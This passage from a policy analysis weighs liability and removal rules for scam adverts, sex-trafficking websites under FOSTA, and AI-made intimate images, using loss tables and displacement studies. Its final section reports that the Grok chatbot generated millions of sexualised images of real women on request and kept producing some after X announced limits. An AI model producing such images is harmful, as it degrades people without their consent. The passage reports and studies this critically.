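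Late discovery makes this worse, because victims of investment scams can take many months to report them, and by then the advert has usually already drawn people in. Looking for scams could also cost the platform money, because whatever it finds may count as knowledge, much as Prodigy's screening of its message boards counted against it in court. Platforms may also remove too many lawful adverts, since wrongly deleting one loses them only a little revenue, while leaving a scam up may mean having to repay a bank.

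The EU's check on financial advertisers avoids the delay because it happens before anyone sees the advert. But scammers could make the advert look less like a financial service. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), some scammers now impersonate a university or a broker and offer free investment tips, then invite people to a WhatsApp group where the fake investing takes place. It is unclear whether the EU check would apply to an advert like that, and it wouldn't apply to any advert on a smaller platform.

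Dividing every loss among more firms can also leave each firm with too little reason to prevent losses. Suppose a platform could spend €60 on a check that prevents €100 of expected losses. If the platform and two banks always split losses equally, the check saves the platform only €33, so the platform won't buy it. If the platform instead owes the full €100 whenever it is the only firm that skipped its checks, it has a financial reason to spend the €60. Australia's approach is closer to the second arrangement, which is an advantage over simply adding platforms to Britain's 50:50 split. But somebody has to decide what each firm should have done and investigate whether the firm did it. Firms that meet the standard also have no financial reason to do better.

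Singapore's fixed order of liability simplifies the investigation but weakens the telecom firm's incentive to prevent scams. If the bank and the telecom firm have both failed in their duties, the bank pays and the telecom firm owes nothing, so telecom firms pay less often when banks fail more often.

### Who should be covered, and how fast they should pay

Australian banks want the framework extended to crypto exchanges and dating apps, but the digital asset industry objects to being added. The government has promised to bring in more industries where needed.

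The case for including crypto exchanges is strong, even though banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost. When a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a scammer, the exchange can see the destination and the bank usually can't. Losses through this channel have also grown quickly in Britain, whether or not the refund rule is the cause. Covering exchanges would make the scam harder to carry out, though it would leave a gap, because some victims would use a foreign exchange or a wallet that no company controls. The channel model suggests that the added difficulty matters even when criminals can move elsewhere.

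Dating apps look less urgent, at least if Australia resembles Singapore. Scammers first contacted their victims on dating apps or websites in 886 of Singapore's 37,308 scam cases in 2025, or 2.4%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Cryptocurrency accounted for 20% of the money lost. The first percentage is a share of cases and the second a share of losses, and romance scams can be very costly for their victims, but the difference is large.

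The EU has left a gap for crypto too, because its name-checking rule won't apply to electronic money tokens, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of an official currency. The European Commission has three years from the regulation's entry into force to report on whether the rule should cover them.

The other Australian dispute is over automatic refunds for small losses. Consumer groups want faster refunds, and a system based on fault is slow when a bank, a platform and a phone company can each blame the others. The government argues that investigating small complaints costs too much. If an investigation costs A$800 and 60% of victims would win (both figures are invented), a claim for A$1,000 costs the firms an average of A$1,400 if they investigate and A$1,000 if they just pay. For a claim of A$3,000, investigating is cheaper, at an average of A$2,600. The two options cost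 the same at A$2,000, so the government's threshold is too high under these assumptions, though a more expensive investigation would justify it.

The banks' main objection is that automatic refunds would attract small scams. This isn't obvious, because a refund gives the scammer nothing extra. Small scams would become more profitable if buyers grew careless, and people might also invent losses to claim refunds. But firms that had to refund every small loss would have more reason to prevent them. The rise in purchase scams in Britain doesn't settle the question, because it has more than one possible cause.

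Victims can get refunds before firms agree on who was at fault. Under the EU's rule on bank impersonation, the bank refunds the customer first, and the firms then settle how to divide the loss. Australia could do the same for losses above A$3,000, but someone would then have to bear the loss when no firm was at fault.

### What has happened to scams in Singapore

The EU's rules and Australia's new duties have not taken effect, so there are no results for either. The Australian Treasury reports that Australian telecom firms blocked 109.9 million scam calls and 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025, but this was under older rules, and blocked calls are a poor measure of money saved.

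Singapore has 18 months of figures. These are the losses that victims reported to the police:

| Losses (S$ million) | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 59.4 | 39.9 | 30.0 | 9.6 |
| Impersonation of government officials | 151.3 | 242.9 | 132.9 | 90.8 |
| Investment scams | 320.7 | 336.2 | 178.9 | 169.8 |
| Business email compromise | 88.5 | 35.3 | 19.5 | 57.3 |
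| E-commerce scams | 17.5 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| All scams | 1,112.4 | 913.1 | 500.2 | 410.6 |

The 2025 figures give mixed evidence on whether the framework worked. Phishing losses fell by 33%, compared with 17% for all other scams combined, but the number of phishing cases fell by 27%, almost exactly as much as the number of other scams, which the framework doesn't cover.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the framework with reducing losses. Victims lost S$30.0 million to phishing in the first half of 2025, half the total for all of 2024, even though the framework was already in force. Losses then fell to about S$9.9 million in the second half and stayed near that level in early 2026. If the framework caused the drop, it took more than six months to have a visible effect.

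The decline could have other causes. Phishing in 2025 mostly involved unauthorised card payments, and the major banks were phasing out text-message passwords for those payments. Phishing cases had also risen in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025), so some decline was likely the following year. The police figures also don't separate the phishing losses that the framework covers from the rest.

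Impersonation of government officials is the most obvious scam for phishers to have moved to, but it grew too early for that to explain the increase. Cases more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 to 3,363, and losses rose by S$91.6 million while phishing losses fell by S$19.5 million. The displacement ratio would be 4.7 if the framework had caused both changes. However, victims had already lost S$132.9 million to fake officials in the first half of 2025, before phishing losses fell. When phishing losses collapsed in the second half, losses to fake officials also fell, to about S$110 million, and they fell again in early 2026.

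The other increases aren't convincing evidence either. Losses to business email compromise, in which scammers pose as a supplier or a boss to divert a company's payments, nearly tripled in the first half of 2026. But they had fallen by 60% in 2025, the framework's first year. E-commerce scams rose by 625 cases over the same period, but 326 of those involved Pokémon cards.

If scammers were systematically leaving phishing for scams the framework doesn't cover, the share of cases in which victims sent the money themselves should keep rising. It was 78.8% in the first half of 2025, 81.8% for all of 2025 and 80.8% in the first half of 2026. These figures are consistent with some displacement but not with a large and lasting shift.

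The evidence that scammers changed their methods is stronger. The framework's telecom duties concern text messages, which accounted for only 450 scam contacts in 2025. The Singapore Police Force describes a continuing trend of phishing through Apple's iMessage, with fake delivery notices sent from random email addresses or foreign numbers. These messages travel over the internet, so they bypass telecom firms' text filters. The police don't say whether the filters caused scammers to switch to iMessage, but using it is an easy way to avoid them.

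Some scammers have also stopped using bank transfers. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims bought gold bars and handed them over, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). The police said that scammers prefer gold because it is harder to trace. Other scammers collected cash or luxury watches. Tighter checks by banks are a more likely cause of this shift than the framework, because most of these victims would have had no claim under it even if they had paid by bank transfer. Losses in crypto, which might seem an easier substitute than gold, fell by 43% to S$65.5 million in the first half of 2026. Singapore had been tightening controls on crypto too, including by limiting new crypto accounts for people linked to scams.

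Singapore regulates platforms rather than making them share scam losses. Since June 2024, codes of practice have required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to act against scams. Cases involving the platforms under the codes fell by 36.5% in 2025, compared with 27.6% for all scams, and the Singapore Police Force sees this as a sign that the codes work. The government has since issued stricter codes and proposed fines of up to S$10 million for breaking them. Fines can give a platform a financial reason to block scams even if it never refunds a victim. In the first half of 2026, scam cases fell by another 35.9% on Facebook but rose by 17.1% on Carousell. Some sellers of non-existent goods may have moved from Facebook to Carousell, but they would not have escaped the codes, which also covered Carousell.

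## The 2018 United States law on sex trafficking websites

In 2018 the United States Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking. Much of the sex advertising soon moved to sites abroad, and the law clearly drove some American firms out of the market. But federal agents seized Backpage, the largest site for sex adverts, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA, so the seizure at least partly caused most of the measured effects.

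### What Section 230 protected

After the ruling against Prodigy, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. A website usually isn't liable for a defamatory comment, even though a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints. Section 230 blocked many private lawsuits and state prosecutions, but never federal criminal charges. In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon report that a federal appeals court weakened the law in August 2026. The court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits, so firms may have to spend more on a case before they win it.

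Section 230's protection extended to sites that allegedly helped traffickers. (American law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18.) *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) describes a suit against Backpage by three girls whom traffickers had sold through the site. The girls alleged that Backpage removed adverts that police had posted for sting operations, and stripped photographs of data that could have helped investigators. The courts dismissed the suit under Section 230. A Senate investigation later found that Backpage had deleted words such as "teen" and "little girl" from adverts before publishing them.

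FOSTA removed the protection from sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking, which exposed them to victims' lawsuits and state prosecutions. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the site contributes to trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

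The threat of prison makes FOSTA very different from a refund rule. A bank can treat refunds as a cost of doing business, but a website's owner can't treat 25 years in prison that way. Trafficking is also hard to spot. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, quotes Justice Department officials as saying that adverts rarely, if ever, indicate that trafficking is taking place. A cautious firm may therefore drop all sex adverts and anything that resembles them.

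### How websites responded

Several firms acted before the bill became law.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The House of Representatives passes the bill, 388–25 |
| 21 March | The Senate passes it, 97–2 |
| 23 March | Craigslist closes its American personals section |
| 6 April | Federal agents seize Backpage |
| 11 April | President Trump signs the bill |

Craigslist's decision to close its personals section is the clearest response to the law, because it came two days after the Senate vote and two weeks before the seizure of Backpage. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) reports that adverts for commercial sex dominated the section, but people looking for an ordinary date lost it too. Craigslist had good reason to give up one section to protect its large business in job and housing adverts. On 30 March, C-Fam, a conservative advocacy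 group, reported that many other sites were closing or cutting back.

Other operators moved abroad or blocked Americans. One site changed its registration from an American address to Paris in March, and another moved to Britain in August. The Erotic Review, the leading American site for customers' reviews of sex workers, blocked American users until December 2019, according to *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a draft study of prices by Zeng, Chen and colleagues.

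The law also affected at least one foreign site through its American supplier. Switter, a Melbourne-based social network for sex workers, went offline a week after FOSTA became law, when the internet company Cloudflare stopped serving it. Switter later came back online and operated until 2022.

### Where the market went

The GAO found that many operators had moved their servers and domain registrations overseas, mostly to Europe. Justice Department officials didn't know whether the operators themselves had moved. Their location matters because American police can still arrest someone in Texas who runs a site hosted abroad.

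No site took Backpage's place as national leader. Buyers and sellers spread across smaller advertising sites, review boards and "sugar dating" sites, where people offer money for a continuing relationship. By contrast, when Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, users moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

Prosecutors hardly used the new law. By March 2021 they had brought one case for the aggravated offence, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide. One person had sued for damages under the new provision, seeking $26 million, and a judge had dismissed the case. Between 2014 and 2020, federal prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such sites, mostly under older racketeering and money-laundering laws. They used those laws against Backpage too, so the government didn't need the new law to shut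 it down.

A low number of cases doesn't prove that the law failed, because a law that frightens sites into closing leaves fewer of them to prosecute. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the review, told Filter that three years was too soon to call FOSTA useless. The GAO's count of damages claims also leaves out suits under an older trafficking law, some of which FOSTA made possible by removing the Section 230 defence. Courts have since limited FOSTA's reach. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), the D.C. Circuit upheld the law but read its new crime narrowly. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points to rulings in another appeals court that favoured websites.

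The damage to investigations is harder to defend. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and find trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after Backpage closed. Agents knew the site well, and it generally answered legal requests. (The girls' allegations could still be true, since a firm can comply with official requests while also undermining sting operations.) Foreign sites may ignore legal requests, and getting evidence through another government can take months or years.

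A fall in adverts can therefore leave just as many victims undiscovered. Suppose 1,000 adverts include 20 for trafficking victims, and police find eight of those victims. After a crackdown, 750 adverts appear on websites abroad, including 15 for victims, but police find only three of them. Advertising has fallen by a quarter, yet 12 victims remain unfound, as before. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

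### How many adverts moved

Early claims about the law relied on before-and-after counts. Ann Wagner, who sponsored the bill in the House, credited FOSTA with shutting down nearly 90% of the online sex trafficking business and its adverts. When the Washington Post checked this claim, her office supplied a chart in which weekly sex adverts worldwide fell by 87% from January to April (Reason, 2018). But the chart covered all sex advertising, not just trafficking, and the biggest drop followed the Backpage seizure.

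Later counts differ. *The Backpage.com Bust*, from the US government's Helsinki Commission, cites a 62% reduction in North America over several months. Techdirt's *The Utter Failure Of FOSTA* (2018) cites a report by the data firm Marinus Analytics, which found more adverts than before the law.

Zeng and colleagues used Marinus data in a better design. They compared 153 American cities, on the reasoning that the shutdowns should have mattered most where people had used Backpage and Craigslist most. Their data cover 14 sites from November 2017 to October 2018, and their main equation is

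adverts on other sites = city effect + month effect + b × (earlier adverts on the two closed sites × after) + error

Both advert counts are monthly figures per 100,000 residents. "After" equals 0 before the shutdowns and 1 afterwards, so b is the number of adverts that other sites gained for each one Backpage and Craigslist lost. It averaged 0.405 over the whole period after the shutdowns. In a separate version with an estimate for each month, b reached 0.73 by the seventh month, October, and was still rising. The two sites had carried about 5,400 adverts a month per 100,000 residents in an average city, so by October other sites had gained roughly 3,900 a month.

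Foreign sites accounted for more than 75% of the increase. The displacement ratio used for fraud, calculated here from adverts instead of losses, was 0.73 after seven months.

People could easily move to other sites, which looked and worked much like the old ones. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" jumped in late April 2018. By contrast, most people who tried to reach a seized booter seem to have known of only one such service.

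The ratio may overstate how much real business moved. The GAO heard that spam and scams had increased on advertising sites since the seizure, and in a scattered market one person may post the same advert on several sites. The ratio may also understate the movement, because it excludes adverts on sites outside the sample.

The study also can't isolate FOSTA's effect. The month effects absorb anything that affected every city equally, including any general deterrent effect of the law, so b captures the effect of the two shutdowns. Craigslist's closure was probably a response to FOSTA, but the seizure of Backpage was not, and the study combines them. The GAO likewise concluded that the two events were too close together to separate.

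### Whether trafficking fell

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on trafficking or violence. The ranges below follow from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

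The study calls these null results precise, but the range for trafficking is wide enough to include a large success or a serious failure. The homicide result is also inconclusive. Earlier research cited in the study found that Craigslist's entry into the sex advertising market cut female homicides by 10–17%. If the shutdowns had fully reversed that effect, female homicides would have risen by 11–20%, which is within the study's range for homicides.

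The best quantitative evidence for the law comes from prices. In their draft, Zeng and colleagues reason that if FOSTA made it harder to sell minors, the price of buying sex from them should have risen. They collected 4,730 customer reviews from July 2017 to December 2018 and compared hourly rates for the youngest people listed with rates for everyone else. The youngest group's rates rose by 7–17% relative to the others. Some of the remaining advertising sites had also tightened their rules on minors, which plausibly explains the increase.

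But the review site had no category for anyone under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor from the ages customers reported. The youngest group accounts for only about 400 reviews, and some versions of the analysis give smaller estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Erotic Review's withdrawal may also have brought different customers to the site they studied. The result is encouraging, but it's too uncertain to show whether fewer traffickers were selling children.

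FOSTA can be defended even if trafficking didn't fall. A site that knowingly profits from the sale of a child arguably owes that child compensation, and Section 230 had been an obstacle to claiming it. The Helsinki Commission emphasises the right to sue under FOSTA. Supporters also see a benefit in breaking up the market, since traffickers could no longer rely on one crowded site to find buyers.

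### The danger to sex workers

Critics warned that the law would hurt adults who sell sex by choice. Someone who advertises online can check a client's name and ask for references before meeting him, but on the street she may have only moments to judge him. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites an English survey in which 44% of outdoor sex workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people who work outdoors and those who work indoors.

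A year after the law passed, sex workers' groups told KALW, a California radio station, that the loss of Backpage had forced more people to rely on pimps or work on the street. *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (Majic, Ditmore and Li, 2024) cites several studies that describe sex workers' trouble screening clients and communicating with each other.

Shah reports a survey of 98 sex workers in which 73% felt less economically stable after Backpage closed and 33.8% reported more violence from clients. The researchers recruited people through social media and activist networks, which probably overrepresented those with strong views on the closure. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* reports lower figures from another survey, in which about 9% said that losing access to platforms had led to more contact with managers, agencies or pimps, and around 8% had experienced exploitative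 conditions afterwards.

The reports of lost income and weaker screening are credible because they follow directly from losing the sites. The size of the increase in violence is much less certain. FOSTA also did not cause all of these harms. Shah writes that Backpage shut down because of the law, but the site was seized before the law took effect, on older charges.

### The firms that American law could reach

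FOSTA put the most pressure on firms like Craigslist, which had American assets and other business to lose. A specialist site could change its registration and keep its American customers. Customers and advertisers had alternatives, which is the weakness Kraakman identified in gatekeeper liability. FOSTA also moved the adverts from a site that answered American legal requests to foreign sites that often don't. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar movement between forums that share AI-made sexual images.

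Zeng, Smith and Danaher suggest requiring internet providers to block sites, because a block works wherever the site is based. Their evidence comes from online piracy, where closing one or two large sites mostly moved users elsewhere, but disrupting many at once led some people to pay for films and music. It is unknown whether this would work for trafficking. Blocking would cut off adults who use the same sites to work more safely.

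It would do little about social media and dating apps, which FBI documents describe as increasingly common in sex trafficking. Many of these services belong to large American companies that FOSTA can reach. But most people use them for lawful reasons, and encryption or disappearing messages can hide what traffickers do.

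## Removal duties for AI-made intimate images

The Take It Down Act, the main American law on fake sexual images, requires platforms to delete such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Like FOSTA, it applies to the websites that carry the material and leaves out most of the firms that help make it. The removal duty began only in May 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced the number of images.

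Three earlier disruptions give some idea of what to expect. After the largest forum for these fakes closed in 2025, posting rose on other sites, though much of that increase would probably have happened anyway. After a model-sharing site banned AI models of real people, users copied about 5,000 of them to another host. Public misuse of the chatbot Grok, by contrast, seems to have fallen substantially after its owner restricted it.

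### The firms behind a fake image

In a hypothetical case, a man takes a photo from a colleague's social media page, pays a website a dollar to turn it into a fake nude, and posts the result on a forum. The website and the forum both depend on other firms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind such images into 11 categories. The table covers the main categories and the rules that apply to them.

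| Link in the chain | What it contributes | Main rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Makes, requests or posts the image | Take It Down Act, most state laws, British criminal law |
| AI model | Generates the image | Arkansas and Tennessee laws |
| "Nudify" site or app | Lets anyone use the model | Arkansas, Tennessee and Minnesota laws, Britain's Crime and Policing Act |
| App store | Distributes the apps | Mostly its own policies |
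| Advertising | Brings in users | Mostly the advertising platform's own policies |
| Payment firm | Collects the money | Mostly its own policies |
| Web host | Keeps the site online | Mostly its own policies |
| Sharing platform | Shows the image to others | Take It Down Act, California and New York laws, British and EU online safety laws |

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that could sexualise an uploaded photo of a real person, with about 40 million unique visitors a month between them. More than half of the visits to the top ten came from people who went straight to the site, and another quarter came from search engines. Display adverts accounted for 2.7% and social media for 3.6%. Banning the adverts would therefore stop few visits at first, although people who now go directly may have first heard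 of the site through an advert.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The duty on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must give people a way to report an image, and remove the image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers sites and apps where users post their own content, but *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that it excludes broadband and email providers.

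The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. Platforms that fail to comply face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC had sent warning letters by the time the duty began, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). In September it was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

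The Act enforces the removal duty with penalties and does not make platforms liable for victims' losses. A platform that meets the deadline pays nothing, however much harm the image did in the first two days. If the platform misses the deadline, the Act still gives the victim no right to sue it.

Legal consequences seem to change how platforms treat complaints. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X, formerly Twitter. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. American copyright law can make a platform liable if it ignores a valid notice, whereas Section 230 shielded X from most claims over the nudity. The audit covered only one platform, but it is a good reason to expect faster removals under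 the new Act.

As with scam adverts, platforms may remove too much. If a platform sees even a 1% chance that refusing a doubtful removal request will lead to a penalty, the expected cost of refusing is $531, more than almost any single image earns it.

The Act will have less effect on sites whose operators don't fear American regulators. One large forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied appears to honour no removal requests, and its hosting and domain records point to Belize. Another site generally seems to comply. On a third, posts disappear within days anyway, so a request may arrive after other people have seen and saved the image.

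### Rules aimed at the tools

Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states on fake intimate images. Most target the individuals who make, request or share the images, and only five explicitly address technology firms. California requires social media platforms to provide a way to report images. New York lets victims ask a court to order a website to remove them. Texas has made it a crime to create the images, with special provisions for AI developers.

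The other two state laws regulate the tools in different ways. Tennessee made it an offence to produce or distribute software designed for making such images. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make them if the firm lacked reasonable safeguards. Arkansas's law is therefore the closest to a negligence rule, although the state brings the case rather than the victim.

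Minnesota passed a stricter law in May 2026. As Ding and colleagues quote it, a site or app must not "allow" anyone to nudify a picture with it, and the quoted passage doesn't mention reasonable safeguards. Read literally, the law would apply to a general photo editor whose filters failed once. Shavell's reasoning about strict liability suggests that a cautious firm might stop offering edits of people in Minnesota. xAI, which makes Grok, asked a federal court in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for the tools or for xAI, considers the law far too broad and almost certainly unconstitutional.

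Victims who sue the person who made an image often face the judgment-proof problem, because the maker may be a student with no money or a stranger they can't identify. In 2024, Congress considered but did not pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would have given victims a federal right to sue. Public authorities and platforms have more resources. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024, and Meta sued the company behind one app in 2025. Legal action, platform moderation and regulation have closed some sites, but the industry as a whole has adapted, according to Lakatos in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

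Britain has gone further than American federal law. Sharing these images was already a crime in Britain, and making or requesting them became one on 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April, makes it a crime to supply nudify tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images. Parliament passed the offence of making the images in 2025, months before it took effect, so the ban on supplying tools may not take effect immediately either.

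Foreign operators may ignore the ban. Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages properly since July 2025, but in April 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open 163 of the 181 nudify sites from Britain, and only two verified that users were adults. A criminal ban might still work indirectly if it leads search engines and hosting firms to stop serving these sites.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covers Grok because Grok is part of X. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks these duties, but the fine doesn't compensate the people shown in AI-made intimate images.

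### After the largest forum closed

MrDeepfakes, the largest forum for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Its operators said in a notice that it closed because a service provider had permanently cut it off. No one has confirmed that the provider did so because of the Act.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. Each site has sections for fakes and sections for other pornography. The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each fakes section, they found the mix of other sections that best matched its activity before the House vote, then used that mix to estimate how many posts the fakes section would have had without the Act and the closure.

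| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, AI and other fakes | 737 | 111 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | 17 | – | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | – | No |
| Anonymous message board, requests | 3,294 | – | Borderline |

The last result is borderline because the board had too few other sections for a stronger test. The researchers also read a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, and 86% were requests for a sexual fake of a real person. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

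The study is good evidence that the Act's passage and the forum's closure didn't suppress fakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that they moved people there. Posting on Site A began to exceed its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. A British deadline for online safety checks fell at the same time, and users may have been reacting to it or anticipating the American law. The message board was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its normal level of activity harder to judge.

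A bigger problem is that the comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography. If AI image tools became better or more popular during 2025, fakes would have grown faster than other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The synthetic control estimate would have included that growth in the effect of the closure.

The increase on Site A is probably too large for former members of MrDeepfakes to account for most of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, by the count that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use, or roughly 134 a week. The increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. The forum was probably busier than average in its last year, and a post on one site isn't equivalent to a post on another, but fast growth in AI fakes is still a likelier explanation than a displacement ratio above 5.

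The study also can't show whether casual viewers stopped or moved to other sites, because it counted posts on those sites and people who only watch don't appear in such counts. MrDeepfakes had more than 650,000 users, but fewer than 2,000 contributors had posted media. When police seized booter sites, the replacements drew far fewer visits, and the sites that replaced MrDeepfakes may have as well.

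People kept making the images. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading nudify sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% from six months earlier, before the closure. The closure removed a place to share fakes and find people who would make them, but people could still make them on the nudify sites.

### Pressure on payment firms and app stores

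Payment firms and app stores can cut off a seller without a court order. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to six payment companies, asking them to refuse business from sellers of AI-made intimate images and the tools used to make them. The attorneys general also asked the big search engines to steer users away from these images and tools. The letters imposed no new liability, so any effect depended on the firms' own policies and their fear of future lawsuits.

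The best-documented case involves a large site for sharing AI models, where some users had published files that adapt a general image model to reproduce one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of these files, mostly on this site, which together had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 files that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women.

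According to Ding and colleagues, the site banned models of real people in April 2025. Users then copied about 5,000 of them, or about one in seven, to another large host. This is a displacement ratio of about 0.14 by number of models.

That ratio probably understates how much abuse continued. People were more likely to save popular models than obscure ones, and some will have kept copies privately. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that models already downloaded keep working after a ban. The ban made it harder for newcomers to find a model of a particular woman, but didn't stop users who already had one. Counting new downloads on both sites would better show how many newcomers gave up.

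It is also hard to say how much of this was due to payment firms. The site's card processor withdrew in May, and the site turned to cryptocurrency. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the April rules as preparation for closer scrutiny, with the Take It Down Act about to pass. A payment firm can demand stricter rules while a site wants to keep taking cards, but it loses that influence once it leaves and the site learns to do without them.

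Many nudify sites already get around the card companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites in detail and found that what looks like an ordinary card payment may go through a cryptocurrency intermediary. This makes it hard for card companies to identify the seller. Paying this way may put off some customers, as it did at the DDoS-for-hire service vDOS, but nobody has measured how many.

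App stores appear to have had clearer success. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photos. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times. Both companies removed most of the apps, yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found others in March. The same searches returned nothing in June, but they would have missed any app that can undress people in photos but leaves "nudify" out of its description.

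### Limits on Grok

Unlike a nudify site, Grok can post its pictures publicly on X. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared beneath her post. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, using a broader definition that included men and children, put the share at 65%.

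On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. On 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. A separate limit on generating new pictures of this kind applied only in countries where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

| Period | What researchers counted | Result |
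|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 8 January | Images that Grok posted on X | At least 41% sexualised women |
| February | Public requests to change a woman's appearance | Over 33,000 |
| March | Public requests to change a woman's appearance | Over 15,000 |
| 19 February to 27 March | Public conversations in which Grok made an image | About 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person on request |

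The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 428,000 requests to Grok for intimate images from November to the end of March, mostly from the weeks around New Year. It concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped complying, but Fontana and colleagues show that it had not. They collected 2 million public conversations, checked the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had made an image, and confirmed 1,526 cases.

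The 41% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of images that looked sexualised and the second covers conversations in which the user explicitly asked for that result. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the limits, so they don't estimate a change. But public abuse almost certainly declined, since differences in definition are unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially when public requests were also falling.

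X's limits probably explain only part of the decline. Requests peaked when the news coverage did, and some users would have lost interest once the craze passed. But the first limit had an immediate effect. When X began to charge for the images, their number dropped significantly. A subscription makes an attempt more expensive and leaves a payment record that might worry someone who wants to stay anonymous.

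Among the users who remained, 839 people were behind the 1,526 confirmed cases. The 170 who had made repeated requests accounted for 56% of the total, and nine people accounted for a fifth. This is what one would expect if a fee and a filter had driven away casual users but not determined ones, although nobody has measured how concentrated the requests were in early January.

Some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, where the limits did not apply in January and people could still make sexual images in private. Only xAI could count those images, so the displacement ratio is unknown. Even if every user had moved, the women pictured would have suffered less harm, because strangers would no longer have seen a degrading picture under a woman's own post. But a user can still post a privately made image elsewhere, and the victim may not find out until someone shows it to her.

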